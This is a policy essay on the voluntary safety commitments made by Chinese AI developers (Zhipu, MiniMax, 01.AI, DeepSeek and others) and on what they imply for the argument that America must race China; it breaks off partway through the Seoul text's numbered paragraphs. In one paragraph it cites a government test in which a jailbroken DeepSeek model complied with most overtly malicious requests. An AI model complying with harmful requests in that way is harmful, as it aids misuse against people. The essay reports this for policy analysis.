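# Chinese AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments in the Argument over Racing China

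## What the Chinese developers signed and why it matters to the race argument

Between May 2024 and February 2025, most of the leading Chinese developers of large AI models signed at least one of two sets of voluntary safety promises. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The Beijing developer Zhipu was among the first 16 companies to sign. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, released the second, the AI Safety Commitments (the Chinese Commitments), with 17 Chinese signatories.

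The Chinese developers' promises matter outside China because they bear on the race argument. According to this argument, American AI developers should not restrain themselves, because Chinese developers would not do the same and would take the lead. Anyone who accepts it needs a reason to discount the Chinese promises. Advocates of American restraint cite the same promises as a sign that China might reciprocate.

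### The race argument in premises

In public the argument often appears as little more than a slogan. Scale AI, an American data company, took out a full-page advertisement to congratulate Donald Trump on his election and told him that "America must win the AI war", as Singer noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Written out as premises, the reasoning behind such a slogan comes to roughly this:

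1. Whichever country's developers lead in advanced AI will gain a great economic and military advantage, and it would be bad for China to have it.
2. Chinese developers are close enough behind that American restraint would let them take the lead.
3. Chinese developers will not restrain themselves, whatever American developers do. (This is the premise on which the commitments bear.)
4. American developers should therefore not restrain themselves.

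A developer shows restraint when it gives something up for safety, for example by withholding a finished model or spending months on tests while a competitor releases its own.

Signing commitments cannot affect premise 1, and premise 2 concerns capability, on which the evidence has shifted during 2026. In June, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. By late November, Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was facing a delay. It had been planned for that month but may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report relayed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026). Reuters' sources blamed new American limits on computing power and better defences against distillation, the practice of training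 a new model on a stronger model's answers. Zhipu wants to release the model but cannot finish it, so the delay is not a form of restraint. It weakens premise 2 a little and does not affect premise 3.

Premise 3 could be false in more than one way. Chinese developers might hold back because the risks worry them, or they might hold back only if American developers did too. The commitments are direct evidence only about the first possibility, since neither text makes a signatory's duties depend on what foreign competitors do. Whether Chinese developers would reciprocate American restraint has to be inferred.

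It also matters exactly who signed and what they signed. If four Chinese laboratories stopped at some dangerous capability and a fifth, equally able, went on, a defender of the race argument could fairly reply that premise 3 still held in the only sense that matters.

### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires and that usually carries no penalty if broken. Governments have tended to treat such promises as a stopgap. Companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, took a similar view of the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, he welcomed them and added that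 regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Until regulation arrives, the main pressure on a company to keep its word is the prospect of embarrassment. Customers, journalists and officials can compare its conduct with its promise if the promise is specific enough. A commitment is cosmetic if it doesn't change the company's behaviour. On the day of signing, nobody outside the company can tell a cosmetic commitment from a sincere one.

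In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised one thing that outsiders could look for, a published safety framework by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for, at what level they become intolerable, and what it does if they reach that level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, dates the first such protocols to September 2023 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

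Under a framework, a company first names a severe risk, such as its model helping someone build a biological weapon. It then sets a risk threshold, the level of that risk above which it will not develop or deploy a model without sufficient safeguards. It tests its models before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close they come to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is below the threshold. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not bring its risk below the threshold.

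That last step is the kind of restraint that premise 3 rules out. The Chinese Commitments contain no equivalent promise to stop, so the promises of a company that signed only this domestic text are less relevant to the race argument.

### Zhipu at Seoul

Zhipu develops the GLM family of language models and has used the name Z.ai abroad since 2025. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, co-founded it in 2019 with state backing. He wrote in a July 2026 staff memo seen by Bloomberg News that its founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Private investors followed, and The Hindu named Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi as backers at the time of the Seoul summit. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Either side of the dispute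 would find it hard to treat Zhipu as marginal to China's AI effort.

In a statement for the British press release, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He called it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures" to align AI with human values. He did not mention thresholds, stopping or competitors. None of the American executives quoted in the release mentioned stopping either, so his general wording is weak evidence about Zhipu in particular.

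Zhang went further in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, checked eight leading developers for signatories and found no other chief executive who had signed. Yet in his memo nine months later, Tang named fully self-training models among Zhipu's aims for the next two years, which seems at odds with the statement his chief executive had signed.

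Zhipu's common practice of publishing model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run a copy, also complicates its promise. Tang defended the practice in his memo, arguing that security comes from wide participation and oversight. But while a company can shut down a service it runs itself, it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so Zhipu's important decision comes before publication. Recent signs suggest that it treats this decision as a safety matter. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks for safety work, Inc. Russia reported. It attached a similar condition to GLM-5.4 in November, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).

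No other Chinese company signed at Seoul in May 2024. Singer says the organisers had approached others before the summit, and he warns against reading their absence as a lack of interest.

### The Chinese Commitments and the bodies behind them

The domestic text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), came seven months later. *AI Safety in China #19*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, dates the signing to 24 December 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, dates its English copy to 1 December, probably as a stand-in for the month.

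Unlike a typical American trade association, AIIA operates under the guidance of a government ministry, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president is also AIIA's secretary-general. Singer writes that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge on which Chinese regulators later based binding rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

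The role of a ministry's think tank, CAICT, both weakens and strengthens the commitments as evidence on premise 3. A Chinese company has good reasons to sign what such a think tank proposes, whether or not it intends to restrain its AI development, so the signature alone is weak evidence of its intentions. But CAICT has also followed up on the commitments, asking the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI took this request as a sign of serious intent, while noting that the commitments lack binding enforcement.

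Singer saw the domestic text as a likely step towards the international one. He argued that China often launches its own version of an idea before joining the foreign one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first AI summit. In late January 2025, he hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul list in time for the Paris summit.

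Two Chinese developers signed the commitments ten days after he wrote. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was updated on 7 February 2025 to add new signatories. MLex (2025) named them as MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and Nvidia and Magic from the United States. MiniMax, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, makes multimodal models and character chatbots. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models and was founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive.

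The two companies joined the list on Friday 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, and their safety frameworks were due at the summit. A company that signs so late either has nearly finished its framework or expects nobody to enforce the deadline. People disagree about whether any of the three Chinese signatories has published an adequate framework.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released a revised version of the Chinese text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. They released it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CAICT describes the framework as building on the December 2024 commitments, in an account that the Chinese site Secrss republished with the full text. The revision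 adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to guard against the misuse of advanced systems.

It is less clear which companies have committed to the revised text. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader objected in a comment under the article that no company had yet signed the revised text, because it was a plan for AIIA's later work, and added that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that July how they were carrying out the original promises. The reader seems to be right that no company had signed, or at least the published text is consistent with that claim. It has no list of signatories, and CAICT speaks only of working with companies that have signed. DeepSeek's missing name is therefore poor evidence that it backed out.

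### Who signed which text

AGORA's English copy of the Chinese Commitments lists the 17 signatories by their registered names, some translated word for word. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI and "Xiyu" is MiniMax; Concordia AI lists all three among the signatories under their familiar names. The signatory from ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is its cloud subsidiary, "Volcano Engine".

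| Company | Seoul Commitments | Chinese Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed 21 May 2024 | Signed December 2024 |
| MiniMax | Added 7 February 2025 | Signed December 2024 |
| 01.AI | Added 7 February 2025 | Signed December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed December 2024 |
| Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Ant, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 360, Fourth Paradigm, China Telecom's AI company, China Mobile | Not signed | Signed December 2024 |

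Fourteen of the 17 thus signed only the text that contains no promise to stop. DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing from the Seoul list in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers' records on it. The convergence that Singer hoped for reached two start-ups but none of the large technology companies. Alibaba has invested in all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list but has not signed it.

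Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, is on neither list. In January 2025, Singer counted it among the Chinese companies whose models competed with OpenAI's o1, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. AIIA described its 17 signatories as the first, so others could sign later. Based on the published lists, though, a defender of premise 3 can cite at least one strong Chinese laboratory that signed neither text.

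## Identifying what each side claims about the commitments

People who make the race argument in public rarely mention the Chinese developers' commitments. In 2025 OpenAI's policy staff and a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz both argued that America must stay ahead of China, but neither mentioned the commitments. The most explicit dismissals come from a project that studies Chinese media and from a sceptic in the AI safety community, neither of whom was arguing for a race. Readers have to piece together much of the race side's case against the commitments from arguments about treaties, Chinese law or DeepSeek.

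### Advocates of racing who do not mention the promises

*Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the Andreessen Horowitz co-founder found that talks in Washington change once somebody brings up China. No Chinese developer had signed either text by July 2023, so he had no commitments by Chinese developers to leave out. By January 2025, DeepSeek had signed the Chinese Commitments, about a month before it released its R1 model. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that he likened the release to the Soviet launch of the first satellite. That comparison concerns capability, so a safety promise would not have answered it.

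His colleague Anjney Midha came closer to premise 3, the claim that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves whatever American developers do. At a conference in April 2025, Midha said that American AI companies should focus on growth instead of holding back over possible harmful uses. He described DeepSeek's success as a message from China's developers to the West that it could slow down if it liked, but "we sure as hell aren't slowing ourselves down". Semafor's *The US 'must win' the AI race with China* (2025), a short news report on the interview, does not mention the commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other companies had signed four months earlier.

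Midha could fairly answer that the Chinese Commitments contain no promise to slow down, so DeepSeek could sign them and continue at full speed without breaking them. This answer does not work for Zhipu, whose Seoul promise does include stopping. Anyone who speaks for all of China's developers needs a reason to set that promise aside, and Semafor reports none.

Vice-President JD Vance spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the summit for which the Seoul signatories had promised safety frameworks. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He later accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, according to the transcript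 in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing* describes this as a jab at Beijing and notes that Vance never named China.

Vance's opening case against restraint does not depend on premise 3. He objected that caution would protect incumbents and stifle a young industry, and those objections would stand even if every Chinese developer stopped work. The US government officially adopted the language of racing a few months later in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), titled *Winning the Race*.

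Midha and Vance do not mention the commitments, and these texts do not show why. They may never have heard of the commitments, may think them worthless, or may find them awkward to acknowledge. It would therefore be wrong to list either man among those who have examined the commitments and found them empty.

### Zhipu as a state-backed rival

OpenAI's silence is harder to attribute to ignorance, because OpenAI signed the Seoul Commitments alongside Zhipu. *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a June 2025 issue of OpenAI's global affairs newsletter, led with an item on Zhipu. It portrayed Zhipu as part of the Chinese Communist Party's effort to lead the world in AI by 2030 and did not mention that Zhipu had signed the commitments.

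Most of the item concerns exports. OpenAI's analysts reported that Zhipu was offering language-model infrastructure, private hardware built with Huawei, and advice on governance to governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. They read this as an attempt to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals arrived. To show the company's links with the state, OpenAI cited over $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, government procurement contracts, a role in setting national AI standards, and frequent contact between Zhipu's leaders and party officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

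The newsletter describes Zhipu's interest in safety as part of the company's sales pitch. According to the newsletter, Zhipu was presenting itself abroad as a "responsible, transparent and audit-ready" Chinese alternative and setting up safety laboratories, such as one for content safety in Dubai. This is the closest OpenAI comes to calling Zhipu's safety promises cosmetic, but it falls short of that claim. A company can use safety to win customers and also mean what it says, and most American developers would say they do both.

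OpenAI was also competing for the same business. Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025), reporting on the newsletter, noted that OpenAI had been pitching AI infrastructure to companies in the Middle East and Asia. Besides money from Beijing, Zhipu had funding from a unit of the Saudi oil company Aramco, which had joined its recent $400 million round. A company describing its rival to an audience in Washington had little reason to include the rival's best credential, though this does not make OpenAI's facts wrong.

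In January 2025, about eight months after the Seoul summit, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with the company or transferring technology to it. According to OpenAI, the department's stated reason was that Zhipu advances China's military modernisation through its AI research. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that Zhipu earns much of its revenue from state-owned enterprises. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) presents the company's closeness to the Chinese government as the reason for the listing.

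The department listed Zhipu for military work, which is a separate matter from whether Zhipu tests its models or would stop at a risk threshold. The designation bears mainly on premise 1, since military ties make a Chinese lead look more dangerous. It may also weaken the Seoul promise a little, because a company with military customers might find it harder to halt a model that those customers want. But that is a guess about pressure on the company, and the department did not have to establish it to list Zhipu.

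Advocates of restraint could point to a side effect of the listing. When the Commerce Department listed another Beijing laboratory in March 2025, Elmgren and colleagues observed that the rules permit non-commercial contact but leave the boundary unclear on technical subjects, and they expected this to discourage such contact. The same presumably holds for Zhipu, the Chinese company with the longest-standing promise under an international text. An American laboratory's lawyers would therefore be nervous about a meeting with Zhipu, even to compare safety tests.

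### Whether companies that answer to the state can promise anything

The most developed argument on the racing side is that a Chinese company's promise cannot bind it, because the Chinese Communist Party can override the company. OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2025, in its response to the White House's request for ideas for its AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, described DeepSeek in the submission as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models and cause harm, and that Chinese law already obliges it to hand over user data on demand. He did not mention Zhipu or either set of commitments.

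Lehane used the rivalry to argue against state AI laws. American states were proposing hundreds of them, and he said they would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and so would burden only one side. He asked the federal government to shield American companies from these laws and to work with them on a "purely voluntary" basis instead. In the submission, he therefore asked Washington to trust American developers to cooperate voluntarily, but he did not discuss the voluntary promises of Chinese developers. OpenAI could defend this difference by arguing that an American company faces independent courts and a free press if it breaks its word, and that it can refuse an improper government order. That defence works only if a strong version of the claim about state control is true.

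Remler makes the strong version of the argument. He cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work, and the policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make commercial technology available to the armed forces. In his view, neither the law nor politics leaves a Chinese company any room to turn down a request from the party. He also argues that China's AI rules serve political control, not safety in the Western sense. His survey of those rules covers binding regulations, a national registry of AI products, technical standards and an official safety framework, but not the companies' own commitments.

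Remler does not, however, draw the race argument's conclusion. He dislikes the race framing because it directs attention to how far behind Chinese systems are, while his concern is what they can already do to Americans. His six recommendations concern testing Chinese models, warning users and sharing information with allies, and none asks American developers to drop their precautions. An advocate of racing can cite his account of the party but cannot claim that he supports the conclusion.

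State control also does not settle premise 3. Suppose a Chinese developer finds that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If the developer wants to stop and the party orders it to carry on, the promise was worthless. If the developer wants to carry on and the party orders it to stop, China shows restraint even though the company's promise did nothing. The argument about control shows that the party's wishes matter more than the company's, but not what the party would want in either case.

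Singer drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In January 2025 he conceded that Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones, and argued that because of those ties, the industry ministry's backing gave the Chinese Commitments particular weight. Both readings are coherent. The race side has the stronger argument if the party cares more about growth than about severe risks, but the companies' signatures can't show whether it does.

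### Whether the promises are cosmetic

*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an early Effective Altruism Forum post from the side that wants more caution, dismissed the substance of the Seoul text with a "shrug". It argued that everything depends on where a company sets its thresholds and whether its safeguards are good enough, and that the commitments capture neither. It added that most signatories employed nobody to work on problems such as evaluating dangerous capabilities, and that people might not notice if one of them published a basically meaningless framework.

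The post's criticism applies to all of the signatories, not just Zhipu. An advocate of racing who uses it to discount Zhipu's promise therefore loses any reason to take American promises more seriously. It would then be odd for that advocate to complain that American developers are restricting themselves while Chinese developers are not.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, published a more specific dismissal on 30 July 2025. Its article, *How China Sees AI Safety*, warned Western researchers against believing that Chinese views on safety were converging with their own, and called the December 2024 pledge a "perfect example of this imagined convergence".

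The warning rests partly on the word *anquan*, which appears in the Chinese title of the commitments and can mean either safety or security. A company that promises AI *anquan* might mean secure servers, protected data and content that will not upset the authorities, while a Western reader takes the promise to mean testing whether a model could help build a weapon. This charge differs from calling the promise cosmetic, because a company could spend heavily on keeping such a promise, and change its behaviour a great deal, without reducing any of the risks that worry the Seoul governments.

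Remler makes the same point more harshly. He thinks Chinese officials leave terms such as "AI safety" undefined in international forums to mask what the party means by them at home. China Media Project asks only for caution and context, and its caution seems right about the title. The body of the Chinese text is less ambiguous, since it also tells companies to study uncontrollable elements in AI agents, the systems that act on a user's behalf. The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance text lists that concern alongside bias and discrimination, so a reader can find either meaning in it.

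Anthropic, another of the Seoul signatories, published its policy paper *2028* on 14 May 2026. *2028* acknowledges that growing numbers of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community worry about AI safety, but argues that this worry has not produced safety practices on a par with those of American laboratories. According to the paper, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper does not discuss either set of commitments, so it does not say whether the shortfall broke a promise.

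The paper also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body. The testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek released that version in May 2025, about five months after signing the Chinese Commitments. Signing may have changed the company's internal procedures, but it had not made the model hard to misuse.

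This is a stronger argument that the promises are cosmetic than any based on the meaning of *anquan*, because it concerns conduct, but it is incomplete. A laboratory can run tests without publishing them, and the 13 top laboratories are not the same group as the 17 signatories. More importantly, a company's safety could be poor and still have improved since it signed. Showing that signing made no difference would require comparing each company before and after signing, or comparing signatories with a laboratory such as Moonshot that signed neither text. Anthropic made neither comparison, although it reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous weapons-related requests far less often than leading American models.

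### Whether anyone could enforce them

The claim that nobody can verify or enforce Chinese promises is common in discussions of treaties. Its best-known version in the race debate appeared in June 2024, a few weeks after Zhipu signed at Seoul. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful". His argument was about governments and did not cover company promises.

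Aschenbrenner argues that a government will take the dangers of very advanced AI seriously only when it understands how powerful the technology is. By then it will also understand that a lead of a few months might give a rival permanent military and economic dominance. Each side therefore has a strong incentive to break an agreement and race ahead, and knows that the other does too. He concludes that in a tight race, any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable, at least in the early phase.

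If he is right, a company's voluntary promise would collapse sooner than a treaty, because no government backs it and breaking it carries no penalty. Zhipu's chief executive might have made his promise sincerely in 2024 and still break it when the prize came within reach, or find that the party had taken the decision away from him. This seems to be the most serious argument against relying on the commitments.

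It applies just as well to American companies, however. Aschenbrenner also accepts some restraint. He thinks developers might have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, and he wants a lead over China that is long enough to allow this. With a lead of only two months, he expects America to race on with no margin for safety. He holds that restraint has to wait for a lead, which is a weaker claim than the race argument's conclusion that American developers should not restrain themselves.

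*Panda vs. Eagle*, an essay written in reply, accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but rejects his policy. It argues that cooperation with China would serve the American national interest better than an adversarial strategy, and the first reason it offers is that nobody may be able to control artificial general intelligence. If the winner of the race could not control what it had built, winning would bring no dominance, and both sides would have less incentive to break out of an agreement. But both governments would have to believe this at the same time. A government that thought it had solved the control problem, rightly or wrongly, would again expect winning to bring dominance, as Aschenbrenner does, and would have more reason to break the agreement.

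Even Concordia AI accepts that the Chinese Commitments have no enforcement in the ordinary sense, so the two sides disagree less on this point than one might expect. Advocates of restraint value the promises as evidence of what Chinese developers are willing to do, and think unenforceable promises can still provide it. An advocate of racing can reply that a promise is very weak evidence if a developer can break it without consequences.

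### The case for convergence

The fullest case for taking the Chinese Commitments seriously came from Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. On 28 January 2025, just after the release of R1, he argued that leading developers in China and the United States, including DeepSeek, had quietly reached a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards.

Signatories of both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments promise to attack their own models in search of severe dangers (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to build internal organisations responsible for safety. Some passages use identical language. Singer inferred that the Chinese drafters had taken direct inspiration from Seoul, which suggests that Chinese industry had been following an international discussion from which it was largely absent. He also found that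 most of the companies making powerful generative models had by then signed at least one of the two.

This gave him a modest hope that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent, though he did not claim it would replace regulation. Washington and Beijing had agreed on little about advanced AI apart from the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

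Singer also conceded that Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul, and that the Seoul text is fundamentally about redlines, or risk thresholds, while the Chinese text has more on open-source models and the security of data and infrastructure. He suggested that Beijing might regard redlines as too restrictive when it wanted to boost the economy with AI and reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology sector during the pandemic.

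That last concession helps the race side more than he acknowledged. If the drafters left out the promise to stop because the government wanted growth, then Chinese industry accepted many safety measures but declined the one that would make it give up the lead, as Premise 3 predicts. Supporters of convergence can still argue that shared procedures are a start, and that the American companies at Seoul were also unwilling to stop at first but became willing after first adopting procedures. Whether the Chinese companies are on the same path is unknown.

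Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, is on this side too, but his argument concerns the state. According to China Media Project, he has argued that the loose definition of AI safety in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, especially existential risks. This supports Singer's hopes but is not evidence about any company. It also directly answers the argument that the ambiguity of *anquan* is misleading, since that ambiguity can also let the word cover more concerns.

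Concordia AI reported the 17 signatures in a newsletter alongside a warning against unrestrained competition in AI, which one of China's seven most senior officials had given at Davos in January 2025. The warning is more relevant to the race argument than most talk about safety because it addresses competition itself. But an official from the country that is behind would be expected to say this, since a slower race would suit China whether or not its developers intended to slow down.

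### Where supporters of convergence claim too much

The signatures do not establish the consensus Singer claims, since the companies had other reasons to sign what a ministry's think tank proposed. Singer mentions that users could easily jailbreak an earlier DeepSeek model, and that it reportedly gave one of them a recipe for methamphetamine. He does not treat the signature as proof of conduct, and his title refers to convergence on "promises". Readers who repeat his conclusion as "Chinese companies have adopted safeguards" overstate it.

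People also tend to treat the two texts as one. Singer counts 16 new Chinese companies joining the 16 at Seoul in making safety promises. A few paragraphs later he explains that the Chinese text lacks redlines, so anyone who reads on gets an accurate picture. In a later article, Elmgren, Singer and a third colleague are more critical of China in almost every other respect, but they say only that the Chinese Commitments "closely mirror" the Seoul ones. Someone who read only that article could easily, and wrongly, believe that Alibaba and DeepSeek had promised to stop at a threshold.

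A third habit is to treat one organisation as representative of its country. The law firm Freshfields called it particularly significant that "both Chinese and US companies" had joined the Seoul Commitments, when only one Chinese company had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further, writing in a post quoted by China Media Project that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He may have been thinking of a single institution, since Elmgren and colleagues report that he saw signs of convergence in tests that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, ran on Chinese and foreign models. Those tests are better evidence than a signature because they required work, but the companies that sell China's leading models did not run them.

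The race side generalises in the same way. Midha presented DeepSeek's success as a message from all of China's developers, and Lehane treated R1 as a measure of the whole competition. The error weakens their argument less, because a single capable holdout is enough to sustain premise 3, while the case for reciprocity needs every laboratory near the frontier to go along, or a state that can compel them to. Showing that Zhipu is sincere would therefore be real progress for the convergence side, but would leave most of its case unproven.

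### The cooler verdict later in 2025

By the middle of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's own publications were more guarded. A paper on the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that later lent its name to the revised Chinese Commitments, said that Chinese motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited, "as elsewhere". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the government had backed the network mainly to have a part in global discussions. As a test, the paper proposed watching how seriously China's top leaders engaged with the risks of advanced AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, and whether concrete commitments followed.

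Elmgren and colleagues reported mixed results after the conference. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had published a detailed framework for managing severe risks, along with test results, and the laboratory had used evaluation software from the British government's AI safety institute. But the network had no dedicated staff or budget, and no website in Chinese. They concluded that the safety of advanced AI came second to development and economic growth in Chinese policy, and that China had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks.

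They wrote that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, although they described compliance as patchy around the world. Singer, one of the three authors, had looked in January at what companies promised and hoped for more signatures. By autumn he was asking whether companies had kept their promises, so the change of tone cannot be attributed to a more hostile observer.

The reader's objection to the article does not refute this charge of non-compliance against the Seoul signatories, because it concerns the domestic Chinese Commitments. If DeepSeek and others did disclose how they were carrying out those commitments, as the reader said, they did more than the article acknowledged. But seventeen companies could report faithfully on the Chinese Commitments while all three Chinese signatories at Seoul still had not produced the safety frameworks they promised there.

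A defender of restraint can also argue that, if American and European signatories have fallen short too, China's patchy record is less evidence about China than about voluntary commitments in general. The race side can accept this and still claim that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves, whether for reasons specific to China or for ordinary commercial ones.

### The argument over pace in 2026

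Statements from 2026 focused less on whether China cares about safety and more on whether the United States can wait without serious harm. In its May paper, Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster, without prudent testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposed tighter controls on chips and distillation to give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expected to go best while the United States was well ahead.

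A month later, Remler wrote that people in the AI safety community who favour cooperation with Beijing on shared risks are "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. He conceded that cooperation might have merits on narrow technical questions. He did not discuss the companies' commitments in making this charge, so it is unclear whether he would see Zhipu's promise at Seoul as a narrow technical matter or as another instrument of state power.

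The obvious objection to Anthropic's plan is that a larger American lead gives Chinese developers more reason to hurry. A laboratory that is two years behind and short of chips will not want to spend months on safety tests, and the controls that created the gap would restrict Zhipu and MiniMax, which have made safety commitments, as much as developers that have made none. Anthropic answers that a country with a commanding lead can offer Beijing something in return for cooperation. This answer relies on bargaining between governments and gives no role to the promises companies have already made.

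The plan also affects how much the Chinese promises matter. American developers with a lead of 12 to 24 months could hold back a model for six months and still be ahead, even if no Chinese developer slowed down. Premise 2 would then be false, and the race argument would fail whether or not premise 3 is true. The promises matter most if the lead is only a few months, because an American developer that paused would then be relying on its competitors to pause as well.

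## Reading the two texts for promises an outsider can check

An American developer that relied on its Chinese competitors to pause would need some way of telling whether they had. How far the commitments can help depends on their wording, and four questions are worth asking of each promise:

- Does it name an act, specifically enough that two readers would agree on whether a company had done it?
- Does it set a date?
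- Does it oblige the company to publish something?
- Does it name a condition under which the company must stop?

The last question is most directly relevant to premise 3, the claim that Chinese developers will not restrain themselves. But a promise to stop is hard to check unless the company has also published, by some date, the conditions under which it would stop.

### The Seoul Commitments

The only deadline is in the preamble, where the signatories promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release issued the day after the signing, repeated the deadline and excused only developers that had already published a framework. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the changes and give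 reasons.

In the preamble, the signatories also say they will red-team their models for severe and novel threats, protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal staff, reward outsiders who report flaws, and tell the public what each model can and cannot do. These practices are sensible, but most have no measure attached, so a company that did very little could claim to follow them.

Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome, which takes up paragraphs I to V of the UK government text, is that companies identify, assess and manage risks:

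- **Paragraph I.** The company assesses risks before it deploys a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. It considers foreseeable misuse and how well its safeguards work.
- **Paragraph II.** It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitors how close its models come to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
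- **Paragraph III.** It explains how it will find and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds.
- **Paragraph IV.** It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **Paragraph V.** It keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

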